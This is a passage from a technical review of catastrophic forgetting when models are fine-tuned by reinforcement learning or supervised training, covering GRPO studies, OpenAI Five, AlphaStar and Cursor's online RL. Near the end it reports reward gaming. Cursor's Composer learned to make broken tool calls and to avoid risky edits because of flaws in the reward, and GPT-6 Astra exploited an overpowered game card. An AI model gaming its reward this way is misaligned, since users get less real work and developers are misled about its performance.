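The comparison is harder to interpret because GRPO learned some tasks much less well, finishing at 41.3% on the pathology slides against 62.2% for supervised training. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high.

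In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new task and keeping older skills. They taught the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and taught OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on unrelated tests. Supervised training also improved performance on the new task, but the models lost older skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

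Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same with text-only models. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two tests of safe behaviour. The supplied answers came from a larger Llama model.

| Model | Task trained | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
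|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

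A smaller learning rate made supervised training forget less, but it failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more training. The learning rate alone therefore probably does not explain the result of Lai and colleagues.

### Rival explanations

GRPO forgot little even though all three groups trained without the KL penalty in its objective, which is meant to keep the policy near a reference. The penalty did matter in some cases. Without it, Lai and colleagues had to restart training several times on the last three tasks, and the model's score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't there fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when it reasoned before answering. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Llama models learning to follow instructions were the exception and did better with the penalty.

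Both Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trace the effect to on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. Shenfeld and colleagues varied whether the training answers came from the model and whether training made wrong answers less likely, and tested one method for each of the four combinations. The two methods that used the model's own answers kept old skills, and the two that used outside answers lost them. Chen and colleagues made supervised training more on-policy. At the start of each pass through the data, the model wrote new answers and was trained on the correct ones, which removed most or all of the extra forgetting. Answers written only once, before training began, were not enough.

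Why should a model's own answers be safer? *RL's Razor* takes its name from a proposed reason: among all policies that solve the new task, reinforcement learning finds one close to the starting policy. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, and under some regularity conditions, the paper proves that policy-gradient training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

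where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\Pi$ the set of policies the model can express and $P^*$ the set that always earns the reward.

In the paper's toy problem, a small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. Suppose the image is a 4 and the network starts with probabilities of 0.4 for "4", 0.1 for "6" and 0.5 for odd digits in total. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the starting distribution. Always using "6" as the label is just as correct, but the divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

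Across both training methods in this toy problem, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Changes in the weights accounted for at most 58%, even when weighted by importance using Fisher information. In the strongest test, supervised training on correct labels calculated to have the smallest possible divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this account, forgetting depends on the solution that training reaches rather than the method used, and reinforcement learning merely tends to reach one with low divergence.

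The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, but the theorem is about minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$. In the example, the first quantity is infinite for both solutions because both give zero probability to odd digits, so the theorem cannot fully explain the measured law. For the language models, $R^2$ fell to 0.71. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 over their models, methods and tasks, and in some of their pairs the larger shift went with less forgetting. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on its own initial answers, learning to follow instructions moved it by 25.0 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 3.0 points, while learning general knowledge moved it by only 3.0 and lowered them by 14.0.

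Chen and colleagues instead represent the model's behaviour as a curve with one hump for old knowledge and one for the new task. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the underlying difference is that supervised training averages over samples from the target, while reinforcement learning averages over samples from the model. In the simulation, supervised training stretched the new hump and took probability from the old one, while reinforcement learning shifted the new hump and left the old one unchanged. With a single hump, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training. It also began to forget when the researchers moved the target further away.

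Lai and colleagues offer a fourth explanation, that GRPO skips prompts on which all answers earn the same reward, whereas supervised training updates the model on every prompt, including those far beyond its ability. Chen and colleagues dispute that the advantage matters, because REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward, generally forgot about as little as GRPO, though it also learned less. The two positions are closer than they sound, because even with raw rewards, a prompt with no correct answers produces no update, and a prompt with only correct answers produces updates that average out to zero over many samples.

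### Reinforcement learning as a repair

Many developers use supervised training first and reinforcement learning second. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) followed models through both stages in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. In their main task, the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, so the model has to calculate rather than just repeat patterns.

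For an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of supervised training and then fell, although the loss on the original rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues attribute this window to the reward, which gives little signal when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Learning was stable when roughly 40% to 80% of answers were correct.

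A broader experiment used public reasoning data for the supervised stage and mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over six tests unrelated to the training.

| Model | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

The larger model recovered 85% of what it had lost and the smaller one 36%. The larger model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 59.5 to 65.2 even though the second stage contained only mathematics. This suggests that supervised training had suppressed the skill rather than erased it. The model's ability to follow instructions, which had dropped from 61.4 to 52.1, did not recover. The researchers picked the best checkpoint by its test score, which slightly inflates the result, and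 a developer who monitors only the training task would not know when to stop.

### Forgetting under GRPO

The first direct challenge came in May 2026, when Lou, Guo and colleagues published *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They split 200 image classes into ten tasks of 20 and trained Qwen2-VL-2B on five labelled examples per class. GRPO beat supervised training throughout but fell well short of training on all the classes together.

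They then looked at answers that had earned the same full reward. Some were nearly as likely under the previous task's policy as under the current one, while others had drifted far from it. GRPO treats both kinds the same. In groups where every answer was right, removing the reward from answers that had drifted more than average reduced forgetting, while removing it from the others increased forgetting. The experiment shows that rewarding answers according to their drift can change how much the model forgets. It does not show that these groups cause forgetting in ordinary GRPO, which makes no update when all rewards are equal. The harm presumably comes from groups with both right and wrong answers, where correct answers are reinforced equally whether or not they have drifted.

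Their method, RaPO, adds a retention reward to the task reward:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{task}}(y) + \lambda\, e^{-\alpha \bar D(y)}, \qquad \bar D(y) = \max\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \ln\frac{\pi_t(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{t-1}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})},\; 0\Big)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-1}$ is the frozen policy from the previous task, and $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, with $\alpha = 10$, an answer that drifts by 0.01 per token gets 0.90 of the full bonus, and one that drifts by 0.1 gets 0.37. GRPO's usual KL penalty restrains the whole policy, while this bonus changes which of several correct answers the model learns from. RaPO reduced forgetting, and it needs no old data because it measures drift on the new task.

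### "RL Forgets!"

In July 2026, Luo and colleagues objected to this evidence. Their first objection is that older tests contained material the models had probably seen in pretraining. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used appeared two to seven years before the model. A model that practised something similar in pretraining has less to learn, and it may retain what it does learn more easily.

Results from Lai and colleagues partly support this explanation. Their model answered 90.5% of the school science questions correctly before any training, and its best score with GRPO was 95.6%, so losing all of that gain would have lowered the score by only about five points. But supervised training lowered accuracy on the same task to 76.1%. The model's familiarity with the material can explain why forgetting looked small, but not why the two methods differed.

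Luo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRCL, from five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering questions from medical books, navigation, mathematics with diagrams, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the model initially scored low and gave the correct answers low probability. Low probability doesn't prove that a model has never seen a task, since the correct answers to a hard but familiar task would also get low probability.

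Qwen3-VL-4B, which averaged about 34.5% on the five tasks before training, then learned them in sequence. GSPO, a later method related to GRPO, drops the KL penalty. Luo and colleagues propose CPO (continual policy optimisation).

| Method | Right after training on each task | End of the sequence | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 80% |
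| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 44% |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 40% |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 | 7% |

By the same rough measure, supervised training lost 70% of its gain and GRPO lost 18% in the study by Lai and colleagues. Results on the new benchmark therefore contradict the idea that reinforcement learning hardly forgets, but confirm that supervised training forgets more. The average score on eleven outside tests of general ability also fell, from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO, 50.9 with GSPO and 44.9 with supervised training.

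The second criticism, which follows from their bound, is that GRPO computes its KL penalty on the current task and not on the earlier ones. This is a sound criticism of the penalty, but it does not quite apply to *RL's Razor*, which measured the divergence but trained without a penalty.

The experiments are less clear than the argument. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO ended at 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it ended at 42.3% with the penalty and 44.3% without it, mainly because the model learned less in the first place. Lou and colleagues also reduced forgetting by measuring drift on the current task, which may have worked because their ten tasks were all image classification and so more alike than navigation and financial charts.

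### Holding the most-changed weights in place

CPO needs neither old data nor extra gradients. After each task, it ranks the weights within each of the network's weight arrays by how far they moved during training and adds those that moved furthest to a protected set $S$. On the next task it adds a penalty to the reinforcement learning loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} |\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k|$$

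where $\tilde\theta$ are the weights at the end of the previous task. Luo and colleagues argue that the distance a weight has moved is a cheap, noisy stand-in for its Fisher information, because policy-gradient updates tend to be larger for weights to which the policy is sensitive.

Their ablations, which use the 4-billion-parameter model, test both parts of the design:

| Penalty | Accuracy at the end |
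|---|---|
| None (GSPO) | 55.9 |
| Absolute change, random weights | 56.2 |
| Squared change, most-moved weights | 57.4 |
| Absolute change, most-moved weights | 67.3 |

The choice of weights matters, since protecting random ones has almost no benefit. The shape of the penalty matters just as much, which the theory does not predict. The Fisher argument leads to a squared penalty, as in elastic weight consolidation, but the squared version barely helped. A squared penalty hardly resists small changes, so many protected weights can each move a little. An absolute-value penalty pulls equally hard however small the change, so it tends to keep a weight exactly where it was.

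CPO's advantage also depends on the size of the model. These are the points lost between training on each task and the end of the sequence:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 22.2 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| GSPO | 14.8 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| CPO | 11.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

On the smallest model, CPO learned more than plain GRPO but forgot just as much. A small network may have too little spare capacity to keep old weights fixed and still learn. With the other methods, a model four times as large forgot only one or two points less.

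### Later tests

Lai and colleagues revised their paper in June 2026, just before the challenge from Luo and colleagues, and added a test on Qwen3-VL-8B. After training on three of the older tasks, the model had forgotten 0.2 points with GRPO and 7.1 with supervised training. On MRCL, a model of the same family and size lost 9.5 points with GRPO. The tasks must account for most of the difference, though five tasks also give more room for forgetting than three. Neither study separates the effect of the tasks' familiarity from that of their difficulty or variety.

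Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (*CFA*, November 2026) studied the question in a case that should be easier, learning a single new task. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one of three MRCL tasks at a time and tested them on ten general benchmarks. The average score barely changed because some scores rose while others fell sharply. For example, if one benchmark out of ten falls by 60% and the other nine rise by 7%, the average change is +0.3%. They therefore report the average over the $k$ worst-hit benchmarks, starting with $k = 1$.

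GRPO's worst case came after training the smallest model on medical questions. The model reached 99.8% on the new task, but one benchmark, in most cases a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by up to 67% of its original score. Supervised training on the same task had a worst drop of 79%. The choice of tests helps to explain why Lai and colleagues saw general abilities improve. None of their three outside tests covered counting or reading documents, the skills that suffered most here.

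In *RL's Razor*, the toy network learned to classify clothing images and digit parity before the researchers trained it further on parity alone. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a similar network on clothing only, and its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7% when they then trained it on parity with GRPO. The two setups may differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that reinforcement learning preserves old skills best when the new task is already familiar.

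CPO performed poorly in this setting. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its worst drops were 65% after the medical questions and 45% after the puzzles, worse than plain GRPO. The test was not quite fair, because CPO protects weights that an earlier task has changed and there was no earlier task, so the researchers split each run into three parts and treated them as a sequence.

Their own method, CFA (content-free anchoring), penalises changes in what the model predicts on a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. The inputs are 1,280 strings of 2,048 random tokens, so they contain no examples of any skill. At each position the penalty is

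$$\Big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}[\phi(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi^*}[\phi(v)] \Big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi^*$ is the original model and $\phi(v)$ is the model's own vector for the token $v$. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so swapping one for the other costs little. The penalty also gives more weight to positions where the original model hesitated between a few candidates.

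Across all nine combinations of model and task, CFA's worst drop was between 0.1% and 9.1%. Every rival method tested on all nine lost at least 36% in at least one combination. Random text can work because a change that damages counting often changes the model's behaviour on meaningless input too. The paper proves that random anchors cannot protect a skill that conflicts directly with the new task. In that case, the model needs real examples. Most results come from single runs, although three repeats of one combination agreed.

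Text-only models forgot far less than vision-language models in the same paper, which partly reconciles the studies. Chen and colleagues trained only text models, as did Shenfeld and colleagues, except in one robot experiment. The strongest evidence of forgetting comes from models that also interpret images.

The vision-language models in all these studies have at most 11 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know how the link between divergence and forgetting behaves in the largest models. There is even less evidence on agents. Shenfeld and colleagues' robot model kept its skill at opening and closing drawers better when it learned to pick up a can by reinforcement learning, but that experiment added only one skill. In the language-agent study by Xi and colleagues, described earlier, performance collapsed in one environment despite a small average gain.

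## Records of long training runs and of agents in use

Companies that train one agent for months, or retrain it while people use it, encounter forgetting and loss of plasticity without setting out to study them, and some publish what happened. These records can prove that something is possible at full scale, but they rarely show the cause, because the developers changed many things at once and usually trained only one agent.

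### OpenAI Five and its surgeries

OpenAI Five is OpenAI's program for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single PPO training run that began in June 2018. The run continued while the game's publisher released new versions with new items and abilities, and while OpenAI's engineers enlarged the network and gave it new observations and actions. Major changes came about every two weeks, whereas training a strong agent from scratch took about two months.

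The engineers' solution, which they call surgery, turns the old network into one that fits the new design but plays the same way. To add inputs, they extend a weight matrix $W$ with zeros:

$$\hat W = [\,W \;\; 0\,], \qquad \hat W \begin{pmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix} = Wx$$

The weights on the new inputs start at zero, so the inputs have no effect at first, but training can change these weights if the inputs turn out to be useful. If all the incoming and outgoing weights of new units inside the network were also zero, their gradients would be zero and they could not learn. The engineers therefore gave the incoming weights random values and set only the outgoing ones to zero. This doesn't work for the main recurrent layer, because its units feed back into one another. When the engineers doubled that layer, which increased the network from 44 million to 157 million weights, they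 used the largest random values that did not noticeably weaken the agent's play.

Surgery cannot preserve a policy exactly when the rules of the game change, so the engineers phased in many changes, raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%. They learned the value of this from "buyback", an action that revives a dead hero for a fee. When they switched control of buyback from a script to the network all at once, the network used it badly. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teammates and opponents misused buyback, and its play got much worse. When the agent's skill rating fell during a phase-in, the engineers went back and tried again more slowly. Because of such reversals and restarts, the ten months included only 180 days of training.

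The published skill curve shows the rating of every saved version of the agent under the final rules of the game. It therefore cannot show whether the agent forgot how to play under older rules, a skill its developers no longer needed.

### The second run

After the match, OpenAI trained another agent, Rerun, from random weights in the final version of the game. Compute here is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

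| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Game and network | Changed over twenty times | Final version throughout |
| Duration | Ten months | Two months |
| Compute for training updates | About 770 | About 150 |
| Games won against the other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

Surgery saved time in training OpenAI Five. Restarting twenty times, at two months each, would have taken 40 months, although Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they would then have made fewer changes. The drawback was that OpenAI Five stopped improving at a skill level that a new network surpassed with a fifth of the compute.

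Loss of plasticity is an obvious possible explanation for Rerun's advantage over OpenAI Five, but the two runs differ in too many ways to confirm it. Rerun started with settings that had taken the first project ten months to find, and it never had to unlearn old rules. OpenAI Five had trained on the last version of the game for little more than two weeks. Surgery had also left unneeded parts in its network, because the engineers could add parts but not easily remove them. Setting 128 leftover weights to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, an improvement that training had not produced. To test for loss of plasticity, OpenAI would have had to give the old network and a new one the same further training.

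The longer first run may have helped in one respect. Rerun learned to use an item called Divine Rapier in a way that lowered its skill. Berner and colleagues suspect the first agent did not do this because it encountered the item only after its reward had changed to favour the whole team over the individual hero.

### Old opponents instead of old data

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, so every improvement also changed the task. An agent that plays only its latest version needs just enough strategies to beat that version, and it can forget how to counter other styles of play. Berner and colleagues call this "strategy collapse". To prevent it, they had the agent play 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions.

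A large replay buffer would have worked badly for this system. In smaller tests, training on experience about eight network versions old, a delay of a few minutes, already slowed learning considerably. Games against old opponents bring back old situations, but the current policy generates the data, so the data are fresh.

Each past version $i$ has a score $q_i$, and the system picks it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the current agent beats it, the score drops:

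$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the current agent loses, the score stays the same. If the agent beats version $i$ in a fraction $w_i$ of their games, that version's score drops by an average of $p_i w_i \cdot \eta/(N p_i) = \eta w_i/N$ per game against a past version. Because $p_i$ cancels out, how fast an opponent fades from the mix depends only on how often the agent beats it, and versions that the agent still struggles to beat stay in the mix.

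### AlphaStar's league

Google DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a two-player strategy game, and in 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post that accompanied the scientific paper, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why self-play alone was not enough. An agent that favours rock learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again, so it always beats its previous version but never gets any better.

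A known remedy is to train against all earlier versions equally often, but most of those games are wasted on opponents that the agent always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, favour difficult opponents instead. Agent $A$ meets the frozen opponent $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - \Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^k$$

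where $k$ controls how strongly the choice leans towards the hardest opponents. With $k = 2$ and three opponents that $A$ beats 100%, 70% and 40% of the time, the weights are 0, 0.09 and 0.36, so $A$ plays the third opponent in 80% of the games and the first in none.

The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played 50% of their games against opponents chosen this way from the whole league of past players, and 35% in ordinary self-play. The other 15% were against old main agents that the current one could no longer beat and past "exploiters", described below. For this, the system kept up-to-date win rates against every player in the league, so it tested for forgetting throughout training, more often than most continual learning benchmarks do.

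DeepMind found that training AlphaStar against its past versions was not enough, because none of them was trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The league therefore included exploiters, some trained only to beat the current main agents and others to beat the league as a whole. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. A KL penalty also kept AlphaStar's policy close to that of a network trained to imitate human games, so that it would not lose strategies that people use.

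Smaller experiments with one map and one race tested the choice of opponents separately. Plain self-play reached a high rating but had a lower worst-case win rate against its own past versions, so the rating did not show the forgetting. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Nine of the twelve agents in training were exploiters, which probably explains only part of this roughly 15,000-fold difference.

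AlphaStar's games against humans do not show whether league training removed every exploitable weakness, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents could not study it and return with a counter-strategy. League training also relies on saving old opponents as networks and running them again, which is impossible when the agent deals with human customers.

### Products that learn from their users

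Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on what customers do. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how this works for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth on average

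$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%. Because the policy gradient needs on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the improvement was that they saw fewer bad ones.

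*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's agent that carries out whole programming jobs. Cursor can release a new version every five hours and tests each one for significant regressions before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

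Both failures that the Composer team describes came from the reward. Training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on jobs it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The team noticed this second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. From outside, a steep fall in editing looks like forgetting, and a team that treated it as forgetting would have added old examples instead of correcting the reward.

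Neither of the two posts mentions forgetting or describes a return to an earlier version after release. The tests before release offer some protection, but only for the skills they cover. Training data come from what customers currently ask for, so a rarely used programming language gets few updates of its own while updates for the popular ones change the same weights. The resulting damage would barely change an average over all users, just as the mean stayed flat in tests of vision-language models where one skill collapsed. Frequent releases also add a risk of gradual decline. At one release every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, an unnoticeable loss of 0.01 points per release would add up to 17.5 points. Comparing each version with the previous one would miss this, whereas OpenAI Five's engineers rated their agent against a fixed set of reference players.

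Retraining a product this often is unusual. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning for the model behind its Copilot edit suggestions, and it describes several major updates since launch.

### Lessons kept outside the weights

Many language-model agents learn in use without any change to their weights. The system around the model stores lessons as text, which can be notes that the agent writes for itself, records of earlier jobs that a search tool retrieves, or skill files with instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of job. The policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$, where the stored text $m$ grows and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

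Storing lessons as notes avoids overwriting because a new note about crates cannot change the weights that handle boxes. When that note is not in the model's input, the agent behaves as it did before. Anyone can read a bad note and delete it, whereas restoring earlier weights also discards everything useful the model has learned since. However, the agent has to retrieve the right note at the right time. Retrieval plays the same role as the task label in methods such as PackNet, and retrieving the wrong note has a similar effect to choosing the wrong label.

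*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these systems on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose names are deliberately confusing. For example, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes its format, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

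Each system is run with and without its accumulated experience to separate learning from prior skill. The gain from experience is calculated in the same way as Wołczyk and colleagues' forward transfer, except that the baseline is a memoryless copy of the system instead of an agent trained from scratch.

The best result came from the simplest method, which keeps the entire history in the model's input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with this method and 18.2% with a notepad of its own. ACE, a system that updates a "playbook" after every problem, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. The agent loses information when it writes notes, and it cannot predict which details it will need later. Keeping the entire history works only until it outgrows the model's input. The system then has to shorten it, which is also a kind of forgetting.

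The systems also kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Storing lessons as text therefore doesn't remove the conflict between stability and plasticity. For example, a note that prices are in cents preserves correct knowledge until the database switches to dollars, and then it causes errors.

Skills are also hard to convey in text. A warehouse robot can store the instruction "grip bottles gently", but the note will not help if the robot's network cannot control the gripper precisely.

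### Learning on the job in 2026

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), the research group Epoch AI had leading models play Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game, up to 30 times while taking notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models had reason to experiment first, but they barely improved. They tried few of the possible decks, and each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games. Even with an experienced player's written advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI has since written a more specific guide, which helped more, so the original advice was partly why the gain was so small.

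That finding held for only months. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. Later in 2026, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer interactions than the human baseline to carry out a solution on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

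In June, Asawa and colleagues called reliable adaptation an open problem, based on evidence from models that newer ones have since replaced. The newer results show that agents can learn from practice within one game or puzzle, but they do not cover an agent that has to collect lessons from many kinds of work for a year and still pick the right one for each task. Developers are building longer tests, such as ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), whose 134 tasks each keep an agent working with feedback for at least 12 hours.

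Some researchers think agents should not store what they learn in notes. Rich Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's knowledge will always need updating. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments that introduced that method do not support so strong a claim, because they did not test memory of tasks no longer in the training data.
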